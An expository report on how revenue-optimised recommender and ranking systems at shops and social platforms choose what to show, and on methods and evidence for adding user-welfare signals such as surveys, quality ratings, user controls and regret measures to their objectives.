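# Putting User Welfare into the Objectives of Revenue-Optimised AI Systems: Methods and Evidence on the Trade-off with Conversion

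## How revenue-optimised systems decide what to show

A recommender system is software that selects the few items each person sees from a collection too large to browse. Shops use recommender systems to order search results and fill strips of "similar items", while streaming services and social networks use them to fill home pages and feeds. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviews 228 papers on industrial systems and groups the systems by purpose. Transaction-oriented systems are designed to prompt a purchase, booking or subscription, and their usual target is gross merchandise volume, the total value of goods sold. Content-oriented systems are designed to keep people watching, reading or listening, which earns the firm money through advertising and memberships.

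In either case the system has an objective, a quantity it maximises, which usually consists of things the firm can count and sell. These don't measure how well off the user ends up. A firm that wants user welfare to influence what the system shows must put some measure of it into the objective, or use one to limit the system, and may lose sales by doing so. Following a single page request shows where such a measure could go.

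### One request at one shop

Engineers at Shopee, an online marketplace serving Southeast Asia and Latin America, have published the formula that orders its results. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking model behind that formula. Suppose a shopper on Shopee searches for a desk lamp.

The catalogue is too big to examine item by item, because one month's log covers 118 million products. So a program that needs little computation first gathers candidates. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) explains how this works at the Swiss shop Digitec Galaxus. The shop's program treats each visit as a sentence and each product in it as a word, and finds products that appear in similar visits, much as language software finds words that appear in similar sentences. A filter then removes unavailable products. At Shopee, up to 4,096 candidates can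 reach the next stage.

The ranking model estimates, for every candidate, the chance that this shopper will click on it, add it to the cart and order it. It uses the shopper's past behaviour, the query, demographic details, the time and the place. The chances are small. Shopee's log for December 2025 records 26.6 billion impressions (each is one item shown once), 1.05 billion clicks and 40 million orders, or about four clicks per 100 impressions and one order per 665.

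A formula turns the predictions into a single score:

score = a × P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × price + b × P(click) × advertising value + c × relevance

The first term is the expected sales value of showing the item. For example, suppose a shopper has a 5% chance of clicking on a $20 lamp and a 4% chance of buying it after a click. The lamp's expected value is 4 cents. For a $60 lamp with chances of 4% and 2%, the expected value is 4.8 cents. If the other terms are equal, the $60 lamp ranks higher, although the shopper is less than half as likely to buy it. The second term adds advertising income, and the third adds points for matching the query. Engineers tune the weights a, b and c. The formula doesn't include anything that happens after the order, so whether buyers like or regret their purchase doesn't affect an item's score.

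The site shows the highest-scoring items and logs what the shopper does, and engineers train the next version of the model on that log. The training data therefore reflects the firm's objective. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization*, a 2025 paper, describes a model for an early ranking stage on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao that learned from clicks alone. In an eight-day test, the model raised the click rate by only 0.57%, but the purchase rate by 4.59% and sales value by 7.57%. Its developers' explanation is that the wider system maximises transaction value, so the items shown already tend to be expensive or fast-selling, and a model that learns to tell shown items from unshown ones learns to favour the same kinds of items. If they are right, a firm that adds a welfare term to its objective starts with data that its revenue objective has already filtered.

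Some firms now give parts of this sequence to generative models, which write out item codes the way a language model writes words. Most of the published ones only gather candidates. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists such systems at Taobao, JD and Pinterest, which pass 100 to 1,500 items to an ordinary ranker. OneRec, at the video platform Kuaishou, can replace the whole sequence, but time in the app rose by only 0.01% when it showed users its own top picks, against 0.54% when a separate reward model chose among its candidates. The grocery service Instacart uses generative models to write themes for its storefront and keywords to fetch products, and *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional rankers still help order what is shown. *GenPage* (2026) describes a single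 model, tested at Netflix, that builds the entire homepage. Somebody still has to choose the objective for such a model, but it is built into the training instead of written as a visible formula.

### Testing a change

Firms test whether a change raises revenue by running an A/B test. Software randomly assigns visitors to the current version (the control) or a new one (the treatment) and compares what the two groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. From 8 to 14 January 2026, Shopee gave its new ranking model 10% of traffic and the old one another 10%. Sales value per user rose by 1.01% and advertising revenue per user by 0.81%, while the share of queries with irrelevant results fell by 2.29%. Revenue and a measure of user experience both improved because the new model was more accurate, so the test provides little evidence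 about what happens when a firm keeps its model and changes the model's objective.

At Digitec Galaxus, Weiss and colleagues trained three versions of one model, one to predict clicks, one to predict additions to the cart and one to predict orders, and compared them with a baseline that had no ranking model. Changing the training target took a few lines of code. Over twelve days, each group of users saw the strip of similar items about 1.8 million times. The version trained on orders raised sales value more than five times as much as the version trained on clicks, and drew slightly fewer clicks than the baseline.

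Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, write that a single test of this kind at Bing, Google or LinkedIn commonly includes over a million users. They explain that tests need to be this large because missing a true 0.5% fall in revenue would cost such a firm tens of millions of dollars, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. They also found that about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, which is why these firms habitually test everything.

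Most tests last a week or two. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) gives a typical set-up for a shop's search engine: 5% of traffic for each version, two full weeks, and a sample large enough to detect a 1% change in conversion, here the rate of purchase. Whole weeks matter because people shop differently on Saturdays and Tuesdays. Beyond that, extra time buys surprisingly little precision, for a reason that Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, set out with data from YouTube. The same people stay in the test from day to day, so each new day partly repeats what the earlier days showed. If ρ is the correlation between one user's behaviour on different days, the margin of error after T days, as a fraction of the margin after one day, is roughly

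√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

If ρ were zero, running the test for fourteen days would shrink the margin by 73%. The actual reduction for the number of daily users was 24%, which implies a ρ of about 0.55. At that value, even an endless test would shrink the margin by only about 26%, so adding users helps more than adding days.

Platforms also have many experiments waiting to run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It gives an estimated 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year at platforms with over ten million monthly users. All the experts agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results but cannot run ordinary tests long enough to observe them, so they extrapolate.

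### Layouts, defaults and bandits

The same systems also choose much of the page around the products: the layout, the wording of buttons, which options are ticked in advance, and the step at which a delivery charge first appears. These choices can affect the outcome more than anything the user decides. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes under a post. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users switched it on, while 35% kept it on when it was the default, so neither figure reliably measures how many people want the counts hidden.

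Because an A/B test keeps the same traffic split throughout, *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) recommends a bandit algorithm, which moves traffic during the test towards whichever version is doing better. Amazon used one to choose a combination of page elements. Hill (2018), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, reported that conversion after a week was 21% higher than with the median layout. This is a lenient comparison, since a firm would be unlikely to choose the median layout deliberately.

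The American retailer Target uses a bandit algorithm to choose which seven of eighteen strips of recommendations to show, and in what order. The algorithm scores each strip by adding its predicted chance of a click to a bonus, which is larger when there is less data on that strip in similar circumstances. The bonus makes the algorithm try uncertain options early on, and as data accumulate it increasingly favours the strips that perform best. A click counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, compared the bandit with a fixed order for almost two weeks. On the website, the bandit increased clicks by 4.9% and the order rate by 2.8%, and it had largely settled after three days.

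Three days is too soon for a returned parcel to arrive. A bandit learns only from the reward it receives, so a harm that surfaces a month later cannot slow the shift of traffic. Rath and colleagues take a steady bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave at once) as confirmation that the new layouts did not harm user experience, but it is weak evidence for that claim.

### What the outcome measures mean

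The terms below recur throughout the literature, often loosely.

| Term | Meaning | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | A visitor does what the firm earns from | Purchases, subscriptions, clicks on advertisements |
| Engagement | Any recorded action on an item | Clicks, likes, comments, time spent watching |
| Retention | Users keep coming back over weeks, months or years | Daily or monthly active users |
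| Satisfaction | The user's own verdict on an item or a visit | Survey answers, ratings |
| Trust | The user expects the firm to deal fairly | Surveys, repeat use |
| Welfare | How well off the person is as a result of using the system | No direct measure |

Engagement, conversion and welfare tend to move together, which is why firms can treat one as a stand-in for another, but they sometimes diverge. At Digitec Galaxus, the version that sold most drew fewer clicks, because some products attract curious people but suit almost nobody. Conversion and welfare diverge when a customer regrets a purchase, which a shop's log would still record as a success. Retail Brew's *Consumers are still making impulse purchases and then regretting them* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 consumers by the marketing firm PartnerCentric, in which about 62% said they had regretted an impulse buy. RetailWire's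 *Should Buyer's Remorse Be a Retail Concern?* (2023) cites a Google/Ipsos poll in which 42% of Americans said they had bought something on sale and later regretted it, most often because they had not really needed it. These are commercial polls, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The standard example of engagement diverging from welfare is a long session that the user remembers as wasted, but length alone predicts regret poorly. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly students, through 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as duration did, and the apparent effect of duration halved once the analysis included the gap. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 phone screenshots, found that people regretted viewing content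 chosen by an algorithm more than actively communicating with others.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a mechanism by which a platform can increase engagement and then lose the user. Its model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self alone decides whether to open the app. As the platform chooses more tempting items, sessions lengthen until the reflective self expects a visit to be worth less than the alternatives, and the user, by then the platform's heaviest, quits entirely. This happens even though the platform in the model aims only to maximise the user's welfare, because it treats behaviour as preference. The model is theoretical,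 so it shows that this pattern can arise but not how often it does.

Users can become more active while losing trust. Sigerson and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bing deliberately worsened its search results. Users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Conversion and retention can diverge too, as in the games they list that charge players so aggressively that revenue rises at first and retention then suffers. Retention doesn't prove trust either, since a subscriber may stay because cancelling is hard. Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure of welfare, because a buyer may give a purchase five stars on the day it arrives and still be worse off for the debt taken on to buy it.

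### Four things a firm can maximise

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a platform can "maximise engagement". They had feeds in mind, but the four senses apply equally well to a shop. The last column below adds an example for a shop like Shopee.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics | A possible welfare measure for a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break content rules | Share of customers who say they would buy again |
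| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6–12 months, measured against a randomly chosen group that did not get the new features | Change in daily users, impressions or quality | Change in complaints and repeat custom |
| Launch objective | Whether to release a change after a test of 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality | No rise in early returns |
| Value function objective | The score of each item on each request | Predicted click, predicted quality | Predicted chance that the buyer keeps the item and rates it well |

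A firm can add a welfare measure at any level, and the level determines what the firm needs to know. In the ranking formula, the measure gets a weight and affects every page view, but the firm must predict it for each user and item. As a launch condition, it requires only an average over the people in the test. As a company goal, it requires the least detail, but it doesn't change what users see until someone adjusts the tests or the formula.

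An algorithm's objective can differ from the measures used to evaluate it. Target's algorithm optimised for clicks, while the scorecard for its test also counted orders. Taobao tested a new ranking model with limits that protected advertising, and *UGR* (2026) reports that sales value rose by 2.10% while the advertising measures stayed within those limits. The same kind of limit could protect a satisfaction measure, if the firm had one it trusted.

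Changing the objective so that it follows welfare more closely is easy to program, as the few lines of code at Digitec Galaxus show. But systems log clicks and orders automatically and do not log welfare, so the firm needs a measurable proxy for it. The trade-off is also hard to measure in a short test, because two weeks will reveal lost sales almost at once, while any gain in trust or retention may take months to appear.

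## Signals that can stand for user welfare

A satisfaction signal is something a firm measures in place of user welfare, which it cannot observe. The choice depends on how the firm will use the signal. A survey that reaches few users may be enough to judge an A/B test, but it cannot by itself score every item.

| Signal | What it captures | What it misses | Where a firm can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
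| Item survey | The user's verdict on one item, soon after seeing it | People who don't answer, and second thoughts | Tests, and ranking once a model predicts the answers |
| Whole-service survey | The overall experience | Small changes, which disappear in the noise | Company goals, very large tests |
| Trust survey | Whether users expect fair treatment | Small changes, again | Company goals |
| Quality rating | Faults a user may not notice, such as a false claim | Differences between users | Ranking, tests |
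| User control | A deliberate request | The majority who never touch the controls | Ranking for those who do |
| Later regret | The verdict once the consequences are known | Anything recent | A check on the other signals |
| Retention | Whether people choose to return | Habit, compulsion, lack of alternatives | Tests, company goals |
| Payment to give up the service | The value of the whole service in money | The value of any single item | Occasional studies |

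### From a few answers to a score for every item

Item surveys are the most direct of these signals that a ranking formula can use, but the firm must first turn a few answers into a score for every item in the catalogue.

To run a survey, the firm first chooses a small random sample of views. The data are sparse, but Cunningham and colleagues see an advantage in the firm deciding whom to ask. By contrast, a small fraction of users produces most of the clicks and comments, and some people press "see less" far more than others.

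A platform that surveys its users also has to decide how to word the question. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop where platform staff said they had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. The staff also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. One YouTube survey dealt with this by making four of its five options favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

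Next, engineers train a model on the views for which users answered the survey. As in click prediction, the inputs describe the item, the user and what the user did, but the target is the survey answer. The model can score every candidate item for every user, including people who have never seen a survey, and the predicted answer becomes another input to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, and Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining predictions based on behaviour with others based on survey feedback.

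The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain roughly 4% of the variation in what people say. If both quantities follow a bell curve, an item with an above-average prediction has about a 56% chance of an above-average answer, compared with 44% for an item with a below-average prediction. The predictions are therefore a poor guide to any single view, but they are more useful to a ranker that chooses from thousands of candidates, because under the same assumption the top 1% of items by predicted answer would score about half a standard deviation above the average item. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model is as accurate at the extremes as in the middle, and several platforms found that the same model worked better for some topics and users than for others.

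### Who answers

The training data are also very sparse. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that under 2% of those questionnaires get a response, which amounts to less than one response per 10,000 views.

The few users who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users see one. Of the heavy users, 80% are satisfied and 4% answer; of the light users, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. The firm receives 50 answers, 36 of them favourable, and would conclude that 72% of users are satisfied when the true figure is 60%.

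The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to answers from the kinds of users who answer less often. In the example, each heavy user's answer counts 25 times and each light user's 100 times, which restores the figure of 60%. This works for differences the firm can see, such as hours of use. If annoyed people of every kind ignore the questionnaire, the firm can't calculate a weight to correct for it, because it has no record of their annoyance.

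Kuaishou also gets no answers from people who swipe away early. It asks its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, so that the answer reflects a real viewing. The model must therefore use the answers of people who stayed to estimate what the others would have said.

### Two rankers at Kuaishou

Li and colleagues built a system called EASQ that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen and learns from the answers. Users can reply satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

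In ordinary training, billions of clicks and seconds of watch time would swamp so few answers. EASQ therefore keeps a small separate set of parameters that learns only from questionnaires. The main model can read the output of this separate part, but training on behaviour cannot alter it. The separate part learns from pairs of videos with different answers, and its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

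−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is its score for the video with the better answer, s₂ is its score for the other, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a two-point lead for the better video cuts it to 0.13. A further term, adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, pushes the main model to separate the two videos by a wider margin than the separate part does. Only the main model's score orders the videos that people see.

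Li and colleagues ran an A/B test for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the app.

| Change against the existing ranker | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The questionnaire results are direct evidence that the people who answered liked the videos slightly more. Li and colleagues also count the extra watching as a gain, and as a sign of "sustained user value". A week is too short to show that, and a feed that was only harder to stop watching would produce the same increase.

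In a check of the questionnaire against behaviour, the videos people called satisfying were ones they watched and liked more than their own average, which suggests that they understood the question. But a firm doesn't need a questionnaire to find videos that people both watch and like, so the questionnaire's value lies in the cases where answers and behaviour disagree.

Those cases are the subject of Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, also from Kuaishou. Their method, UAME, is sometimes grouped with EASQ as a questionnaire system, but it adds no questionnaire data of its own. It starts from the observation that behavioural signals often conflict, as when people watch a video to the end and nobody likes or shares it. UAME gives each video a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ², and trains the uncertainty to be larger where the signals conflict. The chance that video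 1 should rank above video 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the chance is 87% if each uncertainty is 0.1 and 64% if each is 1. In training, UAME gives more weight to the uncertain pairs, which ordinary training neglects because the easy pairs dominate.

Shao and colleagues used questionnaires to check the result offline. Across three million samples, UAME's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the ranking implied by behaviour and the ranking implied by questionnaire answers. A firm can therefore tell roughly where its behavioural data are least trustworthy without surveying users. Adding UAME to EASQ also made the ranking agree better with questionnaire answers. Their live test is less informative. It ran for seven days, and none of the measures it reported as satisfaction metrics came from a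 questionnaire. These were watch time (up 0.03% over one existing ranker and 0.22% over EASQ), likes, shares, comments and retention.

### Surveys of the whole service

Whole-service surveys ask about a session, a week or the company itself, so they can detect harms that no single item causes. For example, a person can be unhappy with an evening of watching videos even if they liked each one. Meta ran a survey that asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days. Such surveys find problems that automatic classifiers miss, since whether a message counts as harassment may depend on who sent it.

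Changes in ranking affect the answers to narrow questions like these but hardly affect the answers to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being after six months between users of a heavily revised feed and a holdback group (people kept on the old version). When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and well-being did not change. Effects on broad measures are typically below 0.05 standard deviations even after months.

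To detect a difference of d standard deviations, a test needs roughly 16/d² answers in each group, which is 6,400 answers for a difference of 0.05 and 160,000 for 0.01. If 2% of people respond, a firm would have to ask eight million users in each group to detect the 0.01 difference.

Trust surveys have the same weakness. Facebook asked users whether the company "Cares about You", and even large product changes generally produced no statistically significant change in their answers. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Trust may still have changed by amounts too small for these tests to detect, and small losses from fifty launches would add up. A firm that wants to protect trust therefore has to measure the combined effect of many launches against a holdback group that received none of them.

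### Quality ratings

A quality rating scores the item itself, regardless of who views it. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". The same rating applies to every viewer, so quality costs much less to measure than satisfaction. Ratings can also catch faults that the user has no way to notice, such as a false health claim or a copied post.

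Measures of content quality add information that clicks do not provide, because content that attracts more clicks is often of lower quality. Many of the platform staff at the workshop had found negative correlations between quality and predicted engagement, especially for political and health content. Another way to estimate quality is to look at who engaged. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that appealed to people of differing politics tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

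The drawback of a quality score is that it is the same for every user. A diet video may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Someone at the firm must also decide what quality means, which requires more judgement than asking users what they liked.

### What users ask for

User controls are buttons and settings that let people say what they want to see. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) calls them the most robust source of information about long-term value where the data exist, because the user has made a deliberate choice. But the data are usually missing, since only a few percent of users at most platforms in the workshop touched any control other than "follow". One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent or prompting people to use them.

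Even when few users make requests, a model can learn from them to improve everyone else's feed. On Facebook, tapping the X on a post hides it and, according to Meta's *User Control*, trains the system to deliver fewer posts like it. Facebook used these taps to predict which posts people would dislike, and Cunningham and colleagues report that adding the prediction to the ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3%. Some people manipulate such controls by reporting or blocking posts to push down opponents, so platforms limit how much any one user's reports count.

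*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session. Typing a request might suit people who would never search a settings menu. Participants in the 2024 workshop had foreseen such a tool, but doubted that people who ignore a button would write a sentence.

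How a system acts on a user's request matters as much as how many people make one. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals. He imagines someone who reads intensively about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps returning to the illness. If the person asks it to stop and then opens one related article, a system that only weighs the request against behaviour may bring the subject back. Trattner argues that an explicit request to remove a topic should hold for its stated duration unless the user changes it.

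### Clicks that people regret

Users feel regret too late for a system to use it directly in ranking, but their behaviour may give early warning of it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that click logs don't show. Hesitation is a user's uncertainty about whether an item interests them. Tolerance occurs when the user opens the item, realises it is unwanted and continues with it for a while anyway.

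The research began with two surveys, recruited through a Chinese site for software developers, which drew 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted after exploring something and losing interest, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The last figure deserves little weight, because the question described a bad experience and asked whether people would put up with it indefinitely, and people are poor at predicting whether they will quit.

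Next they looked for tolerance in behaviour. On Taobao, they counted clicks that led to no purchase, favourite or addition to the cart. On Kuaishou, they looked for people who watched a smaller share of each video than was usual. Users who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. Part of this pattern on Taobao may be an artefact, because tolerance and activity were both measured in clicks. Anyone who clicked unusually often in the first week would score high on tolerance and then tend to click less in the second.

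The experiment by Zou and colleagues, on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users, is better evidence. The ranking model had previously counted every click as a success. In the experiment, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than their own average. In two groups the model treated the remaining clicks as failures, and in two others as partial successes that counted for less the further viewing fell below the average. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days.

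| Treatment of shallow views | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As failures, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As partial successes, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As partial successes, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily results varied widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% within group 3 alone. Given this variation, no single group's gain in retention is clearly distinguishable from zero. But all four groups gained, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen, so a small real effect is more likely than not.

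Zou and colleagues interpret the lost viewing time as a reduction in waste, while Li and colleagues, at Kuaishou, interpret added viewing time as a gain in satisfaction. Both may be right about their own systems, but if so, time spent alone cannot be evidence of welfare. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues explains why.

### The impulsive and the deliberate self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it still wants more with probability q, called the span of the content. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self finds any given item irresistible with probability p, called the content's "moreishness", and the user then continues regardless of what the deliberate self wants.

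A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases gives

value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

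The user opens the app only if the expected value is at least zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More tempting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| Of more lasting interest | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Of still more lasting interest | 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 4 |

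Temptation and lasting interest both lengthen the session from two items to four, but temptation reduces the session's value to the user from 2 to 0, while lasting interest doubles it. A platform that records only session length cannot tell which of the two caused the increase.

In this model, retention is a poor signal of declining user welfare until the service has lost all its value to the user. As p rises from 0 to 2/3, the user loses the whole benefit of the service but keeps returning because the expected value has not dropped below zero. Any further increase makes the user quit at once. Retention therefore shows only whether the service is better than nothing, not by how much. Real users differ, so a real platform would lose them gradually as each reached their limit. Zou and colleagues add that people may also return out of habit or for lack of an alternative. The same caution applies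 to a shop that uses long-run spending as its signal.

Engagement and value can diverge even without temptation. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one clear video, but five poor ones make a longer session, with a higher q and a lower v. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, it must be either more tempting or both longer in span and lower in value per item. If no content is very tempting and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. A library of science lectures may meet those conditions better than a stream of celebrity gossip. Platforms should therefore find out which kinds of content people watch and later regret, and rely less on engagement as a signal for those.

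In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users with both a habitual and a planning system. They paired an engagement-maximising recommender with a second module that discouraged long sessions. Addiction-like behaviour fell, but in the first version many simulated users eventually stopped using the platform altogether. Updating both modules after every interaction made moderate use more stable. Because the users were synthetic, the result shows that such a design can work under the model's assumptions but does not estimate its effect on people.

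### Evidence on self-control

Experiments can test whether real people have two such selves. The best-known is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. About 2,000 American smartphone users installed an app that recorded their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube, and some of them could also use it to set daily time limits. Somebody who already used the phone exactly as planned would have no reason to set a binding limit. Yet over twelve weeks, those with this option used these apps about 22 minutes a day less than the others (a 16% reduction).

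Another group received money to cut their use for three weeks. They still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact share depends on the model, but the choice to set limits does not, and that choice is hard to explain if behaviour always reveals what people want. The estimate also implies that more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so a firm would make a larger mistake by treating all use as compulsion than by treating it all as preference.

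Self-control also complicates the most ambitious signal, the payment people require to give up a service. Economists like this measure because it puts a money value on free services. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median was about $100. They then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. Afterwards, those people reported slightly higher well-being than the control group and put a lower price on Facebook. The initial prices seem to have reflected some habit or misjudgement as well as the benefit.

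The amount people want to be paid to give up a service can also reflect social pressure. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), found that American students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The same students would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. A student may therefore demand money to leave an app and still wish it didn't exist. Even without these problems, the measure values a whole service, so a ranker cannot use it to choose which of two lamps to show.

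### The charge of paternalism

When surveys suggest that people will not be glad they watched certain videos, a firm that demotes those videos is overruling its users for their own good. Kleinberg and colleagues make this look reasonable by openly treating the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self's as an obstacle. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attacked this kind of premise in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and questioned whether psychology gives any reason to believe that this agent exists. Someone who plans to watch documentaries but watches football instead may have learned something about what they enjoy.

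Surveys have their own distortions. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and the firm chooses how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. In such a case, the firm uses the survey to present a decision it had already made as what users want.

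The usual reply to the objection that welfare signals overrule users is that no ranking is neutral. The firm must put something first, and ranking by clicks favours whichever impulse produces them. Surveys, thumbs-up buttons on chatbot answers, and audits that ask Twitter users which tweets they want at least consult the people concerned. Nobody overruled the people who set their own limits in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

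This reply is convincing for a person's request about their own feed, but much weaker for a predicted survey answer. With a correlation of 0.2, the prediction is a rough guess based mostly on what other people said, and the firm would be using it to set aside what the person does. That is a reason to give such predictions modest weight and to let explicit requests override them. For example, someone who asks for more celebrity gossip should get it, whatever survey answer the model predicts.

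## Estimating effects that appear after the test ends

A two-week test measures increases in spending well but is poor at detecting whether more customers leave, so a firm that relies on such tests can approve a change that loses money over several years.

### One lost customer in a hundred

Suppose each customer yields a margin of m a year and 80% of customers stay from one year to the next. The average customer then yields m in the first year, 0.8m in the second, 0.64m in the third and so on. Without discounting, lifetime value is

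m / (1 − 0.80) = 5m

Now suppose a change to the checkout raises margin by 5% but cuts retention to 79%. Lifetime value is 1.05m / (1 − 0.79), which is again 5m, so losing one more customer in a hundred each year cancels the gain. Any gain in margin disappears if the departure rate rises by the same proportion, here from 20% to 21%. Firms with loyal customers can withstand the smallest drop in retention. With the same 5% gain, a firm that keeps 95% of its customers would break even at 94.75%. Discounting future income at 10% a year lowers the break-even retention rate in the original example only slightly, from 79% to 78.5%.

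If retention falls to 78%, the change lowers lifetime value by 4.5%, but total earnings per customer stay above the old version's until the seventh year.

The extra margin shows up in the first two weeks, but the extra departures barely do. Even if customers left evenly through the year and the firm noticed each departure immediately, 0.85% would leave within two weeks at the old rate and 0.90% at the new one. A test would need about 600,000 customers in each group to detect that difference, by the 16/d² rule used earlier for surveys. Some platforms have that many, but a shop can't notice departures immediately, because someone who buys three times a year looks the same after two weeks whether or not they have decided never to return.

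### How often the long run reverses the short run

The platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together largely agreed that an effect seldom changes sign over time, and Microsoft researchers could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. The experts named three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, very aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the simplest example, a price rise that increases revenue now and probably reduces it later as customers leave. So reversals are most likely for changes that trade users' interests against revenue. Evidence on reversals is also limited, because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, and few firms publish the long tests they run.

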